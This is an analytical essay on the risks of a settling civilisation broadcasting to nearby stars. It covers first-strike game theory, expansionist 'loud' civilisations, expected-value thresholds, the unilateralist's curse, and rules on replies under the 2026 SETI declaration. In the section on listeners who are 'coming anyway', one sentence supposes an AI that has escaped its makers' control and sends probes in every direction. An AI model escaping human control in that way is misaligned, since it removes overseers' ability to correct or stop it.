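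Chao Yu used the same idea in 2015 to revise the Dark Forest rule. A hunter who shoots a child in the forest may attract better hunters, so Yu concludes that the safest course after finding another civilisation is to reduce contact with it and hide from unknown risks. Such a listener probably wouldn't answer a settler's broadcast, but it wouldn't attack the settler either.

Borisenko extends Korhonen's argument to whole networks of civilisations. He argues that any civilisation that founds colonies soon loses control of them, and that each colony could become a dangerous rival. He thinks this forces civilisations to cooperate with their neighbours before they start spreading, because only those with allies survive. The allies needn't keep weapons ready, since they can build them after somebody attacks. Hostile civilisations would then be rare. He expects some young ones that expand carelessly,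 and a few that believe in the Dark Forest and attack somebody else's beacon.

Deterrence works only if witnesses can trace the attack, care about it and are strong enough to respond. It is also hard to reconcile with the Great Silence. If attackers everywhere feared witnesses, broadcasting would be fairly safe, and we might expect to have heard somebody. Perhaps we have heard nobody because there are too few civilisations nearby, but then there may also be too few to act as witnesses.

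Jebari and Asker (2024), in *Saved by the Dark Forest*, find some reassurance in contact. Discovering one civilisation close by would suggest that there are many more we haven't seen. If so many have survived near one another, something probably stops them from attacking, and if both sides draw this conclusion, neither needs to strike first out of fear. This reasoning is sensible, but whether it supports broadcasting depends on what prevents the attacks. If civilisations hold back because others might see them attack, a broadcaster is protected too. If they survive by hiding, a broadcaster gives up that protection.

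The philosopher Steven Firth is more optimistic than any of these writers about the trap. According to *Universe Today*'s report on Firth's paper, *First contact could turn out well for humanity* (2023), both sides should understand that communication is possible and that contact has strong benefits for each. Firth expects them to be cautious but hopeful, and doubts that contact would threaten our existence. This contradicts Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis, who think signals alone can't produce a conversation. Nobody can settle the disagreement without contact with another civilisation, but a civilisation that hears a signal and thinks communication is hopeless has much less reason to wait.

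### How far anyone can predict the listener

Dam examined sixteen treatments of whether to strike first, nine about civilisations and seven from the study of human conflict. Ten assume that every player is known, including all seven on human conflict, Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis's game, and Kuusela and Roy's simulation. The other six allow for unseen civilisations, but each is a game with instant strikes and replies, a simulation, or an informal argument such as Korhonen's.

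One of those six, by Noemi Navarro and Jean-Christophe Pereau, suggests that having many listeners offers a newly found civilisation little safety. Each listener would prefer that another destroy it, but as the number of listeners grows, the chance that at least one strikes approaches 1 − c/v, where c is the cost of a strike and v is the value of being rid of the newcomer. If the cost is a tenth of the value, that chance is 90%. But strikes in their game are anonymous, so strikers needn't worry about witnesses.

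Dam then asks what follows if a civilisation can never be sure that it knows everyone nearby. In the model, one civilisation has located another, meaning that it believes it could damage the other by attacking. The first civilisation wants to survive as long as possible, and it can strike, collaborate, or do neither. Civilisations it hasn't seen may attack it, help it, or strike the one it has located, and their behaviour may depend on what it does. A civilisation that broadcasts becomes the located one, so the listener chooses among these options.

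Suppose one course is best as long as no unseen civilisation acts. Let m be the extra time the listener can expect to survive by taking this course instead of another. Dam proves that the course remains better on average, whatever else the listener believes, only if the chance that an unseen civilisation acts is at most

m / (m + a(n − 1)),

where a is the listener's chance of getting through one step of time when nobody attacks, and n is the number of steps after the first.

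The worked example favours striking as much as it reasonably could, because the listener knows that the other civilisation will attack in every later step. Each of those attacks succeeds 99% of the time, while the listener's own strike succeeds 90% of the time. If nobody attacks, the listener has a 90% chance of surviving a step. Counting the current step and two later ones, it can expect to be present for 2.63 steps if it strikes and 1.91 if it does nothing, so the difference, m, is 0.722. Since a(n − 1) is 0.9, the threshold is 0.722/1.622, or 0.445.

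| Later steps | Threshold for striking | Threshold if unseen civilisations never help the listener |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.445 | 0.471 |
| 6 | 0.398 | 0.473 |
| 200 | 0.039 | 0.474 |

The threshold falls over time because of the help the listener might receive. The listener has a 10% chance of dying in each step even in peace, so removing the aggressor can never add more than about eight steps to its expected survival. An unseen friend that protected it from everything could add more than 100 steps over a 200-step period, so a strike that lost it that friend would be a terrible mistake.

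Below the threshold, striking is the listener's best choice whatever the unseen civilisations would do. Above it, the best choice depends on what the listener expects of them. Some expectations favour another course, but others still favour striking. For example, a listener who thinks there is a 40% chance that an unseen civilisation would act, and that it would be hostile in any case, may reasonably strike even over 200 steps.

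Distance makes these limits less severe, because a faraway witness can't respond quickly. Over six later steps, the threshold for striking rises from 0.398 to 0.768 if no unseen civilisation can reply before the fifth step. But the listener can't rule out a closer witness, because its telescopes may have missed a quiet neighbour.

Dam also describes a case, though a contrived one, in which attracting attention protects a civilisation. A strong predator that can attack only once is about to attack the listener. If the listener strikes somebody else first, it reveals itself to a weak predator, which attacks it at once. The strong predator then thinks the listener may already be gone, and attacks elsewhere. The listener's expected survival is 4.87 of seven steps if it strikes and 1.97 if it does nothing.

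Dam recommends neither striking nor restraint. The thresholds for collaborating and for leaving the neighbour alone are also below one half in the general case, so the result weakens confident predictions of friendship as much as it weakens the Dark Forest argument. The one exception is a listener that knows every other course would destroy it. The result applies only to listeners that want to survive. Dam separately considers listeners that value destruction for its own sake, and a settler cannot tell which kind it is calling.

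### Listeners who are coming anyway

An expansionist civilisation would spread whether or not it heard a broadcast. The economist Robin Hanson and his colleagues have modelled "loud" civilisations that expand at a steady speed, visibly change the space they occupy, and prevent new civilisations from arising there. They propose this to explain why humans seem to have appeared so early in the universe's history. Many stars will last far longer than the Sun, so most advanced life should arise later than us, unless loud civilisations fill the space first.

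We see no such regions in the sky. Hanson and his colleagues infer that loud civilisations expand at a large fraction of the speed of light, so anyone who could see one would probably be overtaken soon afterwards. They estimate that we might meet one in 200 million to 2 billion years. Broadcasting to nearby stars makes no difference to a civilisation like that.

An AI that has escaped its makers' control would probably send probes in every direction whether or not it had heard from anybody. An expander that passed this way long ago could also have left a small device in every planetary system to detect radio and deal with any new civilisation soon after its first transmission. Nothing has happened to Earth after a century of radio, so probably either the solar system has no such device or its owner doesn't object to us.

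A reader of the joint letter in Centauri Dreams suggested that a civilisation content to watch us secretly might behave differently once we told it that we knew somebody was there. This is only a guess, but it is a fair point, because leaving us alone while we are quiet doesn't prove that it would do the same after we broadcast.

A broadcast could make a slowly expanding civilisation arrive much sooner. Suppose its nearest settlement is 100 light-years away and its ships travel at a tenth of the speed of light, but its frontier advances at only a hundredth because it spends so long developing each new system. Without a broadcast, it would reach the sender in about 10,000 years. With one, the signal would take 100 years to reach it and a ship sent directly would take another 1,000. If its frontier were already advancing at half the speed of light, it would arrive in 200 years with or without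 a broadcast.

A call might also change whether and why listeners come. A machine that wants to convert planets to its own use would worry about a civilisation likely to build a rival machine, and might send a weapon ahead of its settlers. Other listeners might prefer to leave occupied systems alone and would take a call as a reason to go elsewhere, but the sender doesn't know which kind is closer.

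Starling and Forgan (2018), in *Virulence as a Model for Interplanetary and Interstellar Colonisation*, tried to work out which kinds of coloniser would be common. They treat a civilisation as an organism living on its planet. A parasitic civilisation uses up the planet quickly and spreads early, while a mutualist one looks after the planet and lasts longer. Each simulated civilisation gets a value between −1 (extreme mutualist) and +1 (extreme parasite). Parasites are more likely to destroy themselves when young.

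In Starling and Forgan's model, there were about five times as many extreme mutualists as extreme parasites when civilisations could spread only within their own planetary systems. When parasites could travel between stars at a hundred-thousandth of the speed of light, their peak number roughly doubled. At a ten-thousandth, about twice the speed of Voyager 1, parasites became the most numerous. At a thousandth, they dominated, and the peak number of mutualists fell to a third.

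Starling and Forgan conclude that mutualism is probably the norm, because they think ships carrying colonists would struggle to reach the critical speed. This is limited reassurance, because civilisations with very slow ships would pose no danger to each other for a very long time anyway. At a ten-thousandth of the speed of light, a trip of 32 light-years takes 320,000 years. A listener able to reach a settler within centuries would need ships about a thousand times faster, and in the simulations faster ships favoured parasites.

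The result also depends heavily on the model's rules. Only parasites travel between stars, so it isn't surprising that fast ships help them. They never colonise a planet where intelligent life has already evolved, and the model leaves out uninhabited planets, so it can't show how a parasite would treat a caller. It might still give a listener reason to wonder about the caller, because it's unclear whether a mutualist civilisation would want to colonise other stars at all, except to escape its own dying one.

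### What a request for planets gives away

Michaud, Brin and their co-signers suggest in their letter in Centauri Dreams that aliens would most likely intervene because a new spacefaring civilisation may threaten them, rather than to take Earth's territory or resources. They were thinking of the interstellar probes that engineers had begun to design. A request for habitable planets would leave a listener in much less doubt about the threat, because it also shows that the sender expects to be able to reach such planets and has chosen the listener's neighbourhood.

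Kent doubts that such a sender could convince listeners that it is harmless. He thinks that if humans found a weaker species on a rich planet nearby, our leaders would promise peace and many people would mean it, but history suggests that we would take the planet in the end. A listener who reasoned the same way would discount any assurance that the settlers wanted only empty worlds.

In the game of mutual fear, asking about planets could be enough to provoke an attack. Suppose the listener initially thinks there is a 10% chance that a stranger will strike. Suppose also that strangers who would strike are five times as likely as others to ask about planets. After receiving the request, the listener should put the chance at 5/14, or about 36%. This is just above the one-third threshold in the first version of the game, so a listener who would have left a silent neighbour or a friendly caller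 alone now does better by attacking. Kuusela and Roy's civilisations attacked in similar circumstances, when they were unsure of a still-growing neighbour's intentions.

A conqueror might be less likely than a peaceful civilisation to ask before settling. It would gain from surprise, could look for planets with its own telescopes, and would not care whether anybody objected. Asking also reveals the sender's location, which exposes it to attack. If hostile civilisations avoid that risk, the request is evidence of good faith and should make the listener less afraid. A listener could reasonably read the request as a threat or as reassurance, and nobody knows which reading an alien would choose.

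Risking a broadcast is a more convincing sign of good faith when the sender has only one planet, because the listener could then destroy everything the sender has. A civilisation with several colonies risks much less by revealing one of them. It is also harder to destroy, which makes a strike less useful and may make the listener more cautious.

A civilisation about to found its first colonies is in an awkward position between these two. By broadcasting, it tells listeners that it will soon be impossible to destroy in one strike. If a listener is 32 light-years away and its weapons travel at half the speed of light, the earliest strike would arrive 96 years after the broadcast. At a tenth of the speed of light, it would arrive after 352 years, and by then the first settlers might have left. A listener that feared expansion might therefore attack without waiting to find out whether the caller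 was telling the truth.

The listeners may be unable to translate the message at all, as Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis expect. They would then learn only that somebody nearby has a powerful transmitter and has aimed it at them. The sender would have accidentally kept its plans secret, but it would also have been unable to explain that it wanted an empty planet and was willing to wait for an answer.

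## How to decide when the risk cannot be measured, and who decides

A civilisation that wants to settle cannot know how its listeners would react to a request for planets, but it still has to decide whether to send one. Waiting has its own benefits and dangers, so the civilisation has to compare them with those of sending the request.

### Broadcasting now or waiting

Let g be the chance that a broadcast brings a gain and G the size of that gain. Let h be the chance that it brings harm and H the size of the harm. The settler should broadcast now only if

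gG − hH > W,

where W is the same sum for waiting. W includes whatever the settler could still gain by broadcasting later. Harm that would have come anyway doesn't count against the broadcast.

Suppose the worst loss is a thousand times as large as the gain and waiting is worth nothing. Broadcasting is then worthwhile only if harm is less than a thousandth as likely as gain. If the chance of a useful reply is 1%, the chance of catastrophe has to be below one in 100,000.

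When people know the chances, such a choice can be easy. A scientist who signed a 2015 statement against transmitting gives an example in HuffPost. In it, a large asteroid is about to graze the atmosphere and start fires that will kill a million people. We could divert it, but with a 1% chance that it would then hit Earth and destroy all life. A 1% chance of killing eight billion people means 80 million expected deaths, so we should leave the asteroid alone. The scientist objects that nobody can do this calculation for METI, because nobody knows the probability of disaster.

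Haqq-Misra and colleagues set out a similar calculation in a 2013 paper funded by Lone Signal, a company with its own messaging project. They multiply the average value of a response by the chance that anybody detects the signal, add side benefits such as public education, and subtract the cost. They decline to estimate the chance of detection or the value of a response.

The chance of detection multiplies the gain and the harm alike, so it mainly affects whether a broadcast is worth its cost, which is small. Haqq-Misra and colleagues estimate that transmitting to stars within 50 light-years for a century would cost several million dollars. They quote Frank Drake's estimate of 10,000 civilisations in the galaxy. If these are spread evenly among its stars, the chance that one lives within 50 light-years is about one in 7,000. Even if such a neighbour always replied, the reply would have to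 be worth tens of billions of dollars to justify the expense, but a habitable planet is surely worth more than that to a settler.

How much a civilisation could gain or lose by broadcasting depends on how badly it needs help. Suppose that a helpful neighbour would certainly save it and a hostile one would certainly destroy it. Help matters only if the civilisation would otherwise die, and an attack matters only if it would otherwise survive. If d is the chance that it will die without help, it should broadcast only if a hostile response is less than d/(1 − d) times as likely as a helpful one.

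| Chance of dying without help | Broadcast only if harm is |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | less than a thousandth as likely as gain |
| 10% | less than a ninth as likely |
| 50% | less likely than gain |
| 90% | less than nine times as likely |

The top row matches the illustration above and describes a settler who wants a second planet as insurance against an unlikely disaster. The bottom row describes a civilisation whose star is failing and which has no other way to survive. The settler and the civilisation could agree completely about how aliens behave and still make opposite choices.

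### What waiting is worth

A civilisation cannot take back a signal it has broadcast, but it can still broadcast later if it waits. This gives it a reason to learn more about the dangers first.

Suppose broadcasting gives a settler a 10% chance of a gain worth 1 and a one in 20,000 chance of a loss worth 1,000. Broadcasting now is worth 0.1 − 0.05, or 0.05, so it is better than never broadcasting. If 50 years of observing would reveal the danger in half of the cases where there is one, and the settler would then keep quiet, the expected loss falls to 0.025. Waiting is therefore worth 0.075 before counting any loss from the delay, and the settler should wait unless 50 years of delay would destroy more than a third of that value.

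The benefit of waiting comes entirely from the chance that the settler learns something that changes the decision. If the settler would learn nothing relevant in 50 years, waiting would be worth slightly less than broadcasting now, because the same gain would arrive later.

The loss from waiting depends on the other risks the civilisation faces. If it has a 0.1% chance of destroying itself each year, it has a 95% chance of surviving a 50-year wait, so it loses about 5% of the expected value of settling and should observe first. If the yearly chance is 1%, it loses about 39% and should broadcast now.

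Waiting can also reduce such a civilisation's chance of being rescued. If its neighbour is 32 light-years away and it broadcasts today, it has a 53% chance of surviving the 64 years until the earliest reply. If it waits 50 years before broadcasting, its chance of surviving until a reply falls to 32%. It would also need time to act on the reply, so it should probably put most of its effort into reducing the dangers at home.

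### Could anyone learn enough to decide?

Haqq-Misra argued in 2018 that waiting for more information can't settle whether contact would benefit or harm humanity overall. He tried to prove that the question is undecidable, meaning that no method of calculation is sure to answer it.

Haqq-Misra imagines a program that receives everything we know, including astronomical observations, deductions about societies and risk analyses. Its answer can be that contact is beneficial or that it is harmful, or it can keep running without reaching an answer. He then defines a second program that halts if and only if the first gives an answer. We can therefore know whether we will ever get an answer only if we know whether the second program will halt. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no general method can tell, for every possible program, whether it will halt. Haqq-Misra concludes that nobody can settle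 the question of contact before detecting another civilisation.

This proof doesn't work, because it runs in the wrong direction. To show that a question is as hard as Turing's, one has to show that anybody who could answer it could also tell whether any given program halts. Haqq-Misra shows only that he can restate his question as one about halting, which is possible for easy questions too. For example, one can ask whether 7 is prime by asking whether a program that stops only once it has confirmed that 7 is prime will halt. Turing proved that no single method can tell, for every program, whether it halts, but many individual cases are easy.

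A simpler claim doesn't depend on the proof. Haqq-Misra credits it to the researcher A. Penny, who argued in 2012 that contact could be anything from wonderful to fatal, and that we can't tell which until we detect somebody. We probably can't be sure before then, but the settler in the example above gained by waiting without ever becoming sure, because it would have noticed some of the dangers.

A settler can also learn useful things without learning anything about aliens' intentions. If telescopes find an empty planet with water 20 light-years away, the settler has less to gain from asking aliens where to find planets. Haqq-Misra himself expects space telescopes to supply a much better list of targets and so make transmitting cheaper, which is a reason to wait. In the 2013 paper, he and his colleagues suggested that observing might show how civilisations are distributed before anybody transmits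 at high power.

A moratorium on transmitting until research has shown that contact is safe would last at least until a search for signals succeeds, and perhaps much longer. A moratorium that ends on a fixed date, or after a particular survey, avoids this problem.

### Three policies, applied to a settler

Haqq-Misra describes three policies for people who can't tell whether contact is good or bad. Each assumes an answer and acts on it.

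Precautionary malevolence assumes that contact would do net harm, so nobody should transmit until a search succeeds. A settler who adopted it would rely on telescopes to find planets. But if contact is harmful on average, landing near residents the telescopes missed is at least as bad as transmitting to them, and a powerful laser pushing a sail towards their star might also attract their attention. To apply the assumption consistently, a settler would have to be very confident that the target was empty, or stay at home.

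Some people would go further and wait until humans have become wiser. Haqq-Misra thinks this would take hundreds to thousands of years, and asks why anyone who holds this view would search for signals in the meantime. A civilisation that wants to settle other planets has a good reason to search, because listening could show it which planets to avoid even if it never intends to reply.

Under a policy of assumed benevolence, a civilisation presumes that contact is good on average and transmits whenever the expected benefit exceeds the cost. Supporters argue that dangerous neighbours would already have acted, and they expect the discovery itself to be valuable. A settler following this policy should broadcast, at least to stars where a reply would be more useful than another telescope. However, Earth's survival so far is weak evidence of how neighbours would act after learning that we want planets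 near theirs. The value of a discovery to scientists also doesn't help predict how residents will respond to a request for land.

Preliminary neutrality is the assumption that the average value of contact is zero. Transmitting then only costs money, so governments have no reason to fund it or to stop private senders. Once either listening or transmitting succeeds, everyone should suspend transmissions while the world discusses what to do. Haqq-Misra supports the assumption by pointing out that none of the few messages that could have been answered by now has received a reply.

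That silence is evidence that contact is unlikely, but not that its average value is zero. An unlikely event can still be very good or very bad if it happens. In the illustration above, the average would be zero only if harm were exactly a thousandth as likely as gain, and there is no reason to expect that.

Neutrality also suits a settler badly in practice. A settler broadcasts to gain something, but on this assumption it should expect to gain nothing. If it broadcast anyway and somebody answered, the policy would require it to stop transmitting just when it had found someone to ask. By the time a reply could arrive from a star 32 light-years away, a settler that had called every year would have sent 64 years of messages that nobody could withdraw.

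Haqq-Misra wrote these policies for humanity as it is now, and all of them leave out how much the sender needs a reply. A settler can account for that need by working out the threshold at which harm would be likely enough to make a broadcast not worthwhile, then asking whether the real chance could plausibly be that high. If a civilisation has a 90% chance of dying, the decision may be clear even though nobody can measure the risk of broadcasting. But for a civilisation as safe as the one in the top row of the table, that threshold is so low that nobody can show the real chance is below it.

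### Letting tiny chances rule

Opponents of this kind of reasoning say it gives the most frightened person the final word. If half of the experts think harm is a tenth as likely as gain, and the other half think it is a millionth as likely, the average is about a twentieth, which is 50 times the limit in the illustration. Even if the optimists lowered their estimate to zero, the average would barely change. A critic who wants to stop a broadcast therefore only has to persuade people to give a high estimate some weight.

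If a civilisation treats extinction as infinitely bad, it must reject any action that has some chance of causing it. Every option, including silence, has some chance of ending in extinction, so the civilisation could do nothing. A rule of avoiding the worst possible outcome fails for a similar reason, since the civilisation could be destroyed by a listener if it broadcasts or die of something a neighbour could have prevented if it stays silent.

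Seth Shostak argues in The Space Review's *Who speaks for Earth, and does it really matter?* that the same fear could also lead us to ban radar, since its beams reach other stars. He thinks limits on powerful transmissions would "hamstring every future generation" that wants to use them on Earth or elsewhere in the solar system. Haqq-Misra and colleagues propose as a working hypothesis that the known benefits of radio far outweigh any danger from listeners, and expect people to keep using it regardless.

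A critic can accept that hypothesis and still oppose broadcasting. Astronomical radar finds asteroids that might hit us, so its benefit is large and well understood, and its beams seldom point at a nearby star for long. A broadcast is meant to expose the sender, and its benefit is as uncertain as its danger. The same inequality can therefore allow radar and forbid broadcasting. John Gertz, in *Post-Detection SETI Protocols & METI* (2016), suggests a slight restriction on radar as well, under which powerful radars would not transmit while their target is passing in front of a star within 1,000 light-years or crossing the plane of the Milky Way.

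Listening is a harder case for the critics. A message might contain a dangerous program or a recipe for a weapon, so searching for signals carries a small chance of catastrophe. Gertz takes this seriously enough to want a committee to vet messages before the public sees them. But he strongly supports listening, because it may be the only way to learn about dangerous neighbours, and he suggests that the US Defense Department would be a logical source of funds. Since listening and not listening both carry a small chance of catastrophe, the settler has to compare the two chances rather than just point out that one exists.

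### One optimist is enough

Even if a civilisation as a whole would keep quiet, one group within it might transmit. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), the philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg explain why this happens more often than it should, even when everyone means well.

Suppose that several actors can each do something that affects everyone, and that doing it would in fact be harmful. Each actor estimates the value of the act, with some random error, and goes ahead if its own estimate is positive. The average estimate may be quite accurate, but the decision depends on the most optimistic one. If each of N actors independently has a chance p of wrongly going ahead, the chance that at least one does so is

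1 − (1 − p)^N.

With a 10% chance of error each, ten actors give a 65% chance that somebody transmits.

| Actors able to transmit | Chance that at least one wrongly transmits |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 5 | 41% |
| 10 | 65% |
| 12 | 72% |
| 20 | 88% |

Wisian thought that roughly twelve facilities could exchange signals with another star. If ten operators each had an independent 10% chance of wrongly deciding to broadcast, there would be about a 65% chance that at least one of them did. But people who run large transmitters read the same papers and go to the same conferences, so they will share many of their mistakes. If all ten always made the same judgement, the chance would be only 10%, so the true figure probably lies between 10% and 65%. However, the operators can reconsider every year, and each time somebody has a new chance to make the mistake.

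Bostrom and colleagues give a relevant example from nineteenth-century Australia, where many people could have introduced wild rabbits. In 1859 a landowner, Thomas Austin, imported a dozen or two for hunting and "a touch of home", and their descendants ruined large areas of farmland.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest several remedies. The actors can share their evidence and try to agree. If they can't communicate, each can require a larger expected benefit before acting, because its decision matters only when all the others have decided against acting. In one model, where the typical error is as large as the typical value at stake, each of two actors should act only if it expects a benefit of at least 0.54 times the typical error. With four actors, each should expect a benefit at least as large as the typical error. The actors can also agree to follow a law or a vote even when they disagree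 with it, which Bostrom and colleagues sum up as "comply in action, defy in thought".

A vote among those able to transmit would be biased, because people who oppose broadcasting seldom build transmitters for it. Bostrom and colleagues raise this problem and consider giving a vote to everyone the decision affects. For a broadcast, that means at least the whole civilisation.

Giving everyone a veto creates the opposite problem, because one mistaken member can block a good broadcast. Gertz wants any transmission to require approval from the United Nations Security Council, where five members have vetoes. If each of the five independently had a 10% chance of wrongly blocking a good broadcast, there would be a 41% chance that at least one of them would. If all 193 members of the United Nations had to agree and each had only a 1% chance of being wrong, they would block a good broadcast 86% of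 the time. A majority vote is much less likely to approve a bad broadcast or block a good one.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a reply posted on a discussion forum, argues that the curse has done more good than harm, and Bostrom and colleagues discuss a similar objection. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most of those with access to the documents presumably thought he shouldn't. Scientific progress also owes a lot to people who ignored their peers. Bostrom and colleagues answer that we may remember the successes better than the failures, and that in earlier times people were too deferential for other reasons. Broadcasting also differs from Ellsberg's leak because people could debate the papers and change policy afterwards, whereas nobody can do anything about a signal that has left.

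A civilisation with a single government avoids the curse, since only one decision-maker can go wrong. But it may lose that advantage by settling other planets, because each colony will probably be able to build its own transmitter.

### The rules in 2026

Humanity has no binding rule made specifically for interstellar broadcasts, but it has a voluntary code for scientists, written by the International Academy of Astronautics, a non-governmental body. The Academy adopted its first declaration in 1989, and its SETI committee drafted a supplement on sending messages in 1995. The Academy shortened and updated the declaration in 2010, and a group set up in 2022 rewrote it again.

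Replies were the most disputed part of the latest revision of the post-detection protocols. Garrett, Denning and colleagues (2025) report in *SETI Post-Detection Protocols* that their October 2024 draft had stronger wording on replies than the 2010 text, while the August 2025 draft offered milder alternatives for discussion. The September version returned to a firm rule. The committee approved the text in a vote held in December 2025 and January 2026, according to the International Astronautical Federation (IAF).

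Under the seventh principle of the International Academy of Astronautics' *Declaration of Principles Concerning the Conduct of the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence*, dated 1 June 2026, researchers who detect another civilisation should take part in international consultations, through the United Nations and other broadly representative bodies, about whether to answer and what to say. Until those consultations end, "no reply should be sent". Under the 2010 version, signatories were to seek the "guidance and consent" of such a body. The new version has no signatories, because the drafting group decided that the whole SETI community should share responsibility for the principles. The Academy has left the consultation procedure to a separate agreement.

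A footnote to the code excludes messages sent before any detection. The code therefore doesn't cover a settler who broadcasts to a star where nobody is known to live, but a settler who observes first, finds a civilisation and wants to answer it should consult the world. Gertz complained in 2016 that supporters of METI already relied on this distinction. He saw no logic in asking permission to message a civilisation known to exist but not to message stars where none is known.

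The exemption has some logic, since a reply is far more likely than a first call to reach somebody. But that argument is weak for a sender who thinks its call might be answered. The exemption probably has more to do with the committee's remit, which is the conduct of searches. Garrett and colleagues say they set aside some suggestions because they fell outside that remit.

Support for the principles is hard to measure. The International Academy of Astronautics (2026) announced that the revision involved more than 350 researchers and practitioners, but Garrett and colleagues describe sending an invitation to over 350 people in August 2025 and receiving 30 responses on the text. Over 70% of those who rated the draft gave it at least eight out of ten. This is a reasonable way to consult specialists, but it doesn't establish that humanity consents. *Some Thoughts on the Future of Technosignature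 Searches* (2026) argues that decisions that might affect the whole future of life on Earth should not be left to individuals or single states, but that nobody has built the political institutions to make them for everyone.

Gertz believes that the Outer Space Treaty already prohibits broadcasting. By his reading, Article IX requires "appropriate international consultations" before any experiment that might harm Earth, and even supporters of broadcasting admit some risk.

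This claims too much, because by Gertz's own account the treaty article requires consultation and doesn't prohibit anything. It is also narrower than his paraphrase, covering only activities in space that might interfere with other countries' activities there. Gertz concedes that the treaty doesn't explicitly address transmissions from the ground and has no penalties or means of enforcement. When China destroyed one of its own satellites in 2007 and scattered debris through low orbits, other countries condemned it but did nothing more. He also doubts that private citizens could enforce the treaty in American courts.

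Gertz also argues that broadcasts could fall under American arms-control rules, which restrict sending militarily useful information to foreigners without a licence, because aliens are "the ultimate foreign entity". He admits that senders could answer that their information is already public. Settlers who only asked about habitable planets would not need a licence anyway, because their message would contain no militarily useful information.

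### Proposals for consultation, and the senders' objections

The 2015 statement asked for more than the Academy's code does. Its signatories, who included David Brin and Elon Musk, released it just before a meeting of the American Association for the Advancement of Science in San Jose. They argued that nobody can predict whether another civilisation would be friendly, and that "a worldwide scientific, political and humanitarian discussion" must come before any message. The Space Review also reports that they wanted a worldwide consensus, which is a much stricter condition because a discussion can end in disagreement.

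The scientist who wrote in HuffPost gives the simplest reason for such a rule: "Nobody elected us." Scientists can debate the risks, but access to a telescope doesn't give them the right to speak for everyone else. The writer wants the UN General Assembly to set the rules, which would at least avoid Security Council vetoes.

Shostak replied that he didn't know what the "decision metric" would be. This is a good objection to a consultation with no stated question, because delegates who met to discuss whether broadcasting was safe would repeat the existing argument with a larger audience. A settler could give them a more specific question, such as whether to send a given message to a given star after a given survey, and what finding would cancel it.

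The model that critics of broadcasting cite most often is the pause on recombinant DNA research, which combines genes from different organisms. American microbiologists agreed to the pause in mid-1974 so that they could first discuss the safety of the work. They met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed on guidelines, so the pause lasted less than a year. Gertz proposes a similar congress for SETI and METI, with historians, economists, diplomats and ethicists as well as astronomers. The comparison is less encouraging than he suggests, because biologists could test in a laboratory how dangerous a modified microbe was. Nobody can run a comparable test on a distant civilisation, so a pause on broadcasting needs an end date more than the pause on DNA research did.

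Gertz would go well beyond guidelines. He wants national laws and an amended space treaty to ban deliberate signals stronger than television broadcasts, with criminal penalties. If a worldwide treaty proved impossible, he would accept one between the few countries with suitable transmitters.

Senders object that nobody could enforce such rules. A 2017 NASA Watch post quotes the argument that once news of a detection gets out, anyone with a transmitter can reply, and nothing can prevent "a cacophony of responses from Earth". Gertz answers that a ban could work without putting anybody in prison, because a powerful transmission needs a large facility, whose director and staff would be unlikely to take part in a crime.

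For now Gertz has the stronger argument, at least about broadcasts powerful enough to help a settler. His answer will weaken as equipment gets cheaper. Centauri Dreams predicts that individuals will be able to send messages that once only governments could send. According to *Space Research Ethics*, Pepsi has already used a scientific instrument, a high-power radar, to send an advertisement for Doritos towards a star 42 light-years away.

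A less ambitious proposal is to treat a broadcast like a large construction project. Centauri Dreams suggests something like an environmental impact statement, which the sender would publish and others would debate. This needs no new world authority, since a national regulator or the transmitter's owner could require it. It would also suit a settler, who already has a list of targets and reasons for choosing them. But the sender wouldn't have to act on the responses, so the statement would reduce the unilateralist's curse only if somebody had the power to refuse permission.

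DeMarines and Haramia (2020), in *The Morality of Interstellar Messaging*, call for a global organisation that would write rules for messaging, enforce them and answer for its decisions. Their main reason is that future people can't speak up for their own welfare. Somebody aged 40 who votes to call a star 32 light-years away would be 104 when the earliest reply arrived, and a ship that set out then at a tenth of the speed of light would take another 320 years to get there. Later generations would therefore face nearly all the danger and receive nearly all the benefit.

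Staying silent usually protects future people's interests better, because it leaves the choice to them. But if one generation waits so long that a reply could no longer arrive before the planned launch, it has also made a choice for the next generation, which will have to launch without an answer or postpone the voyage to ask.
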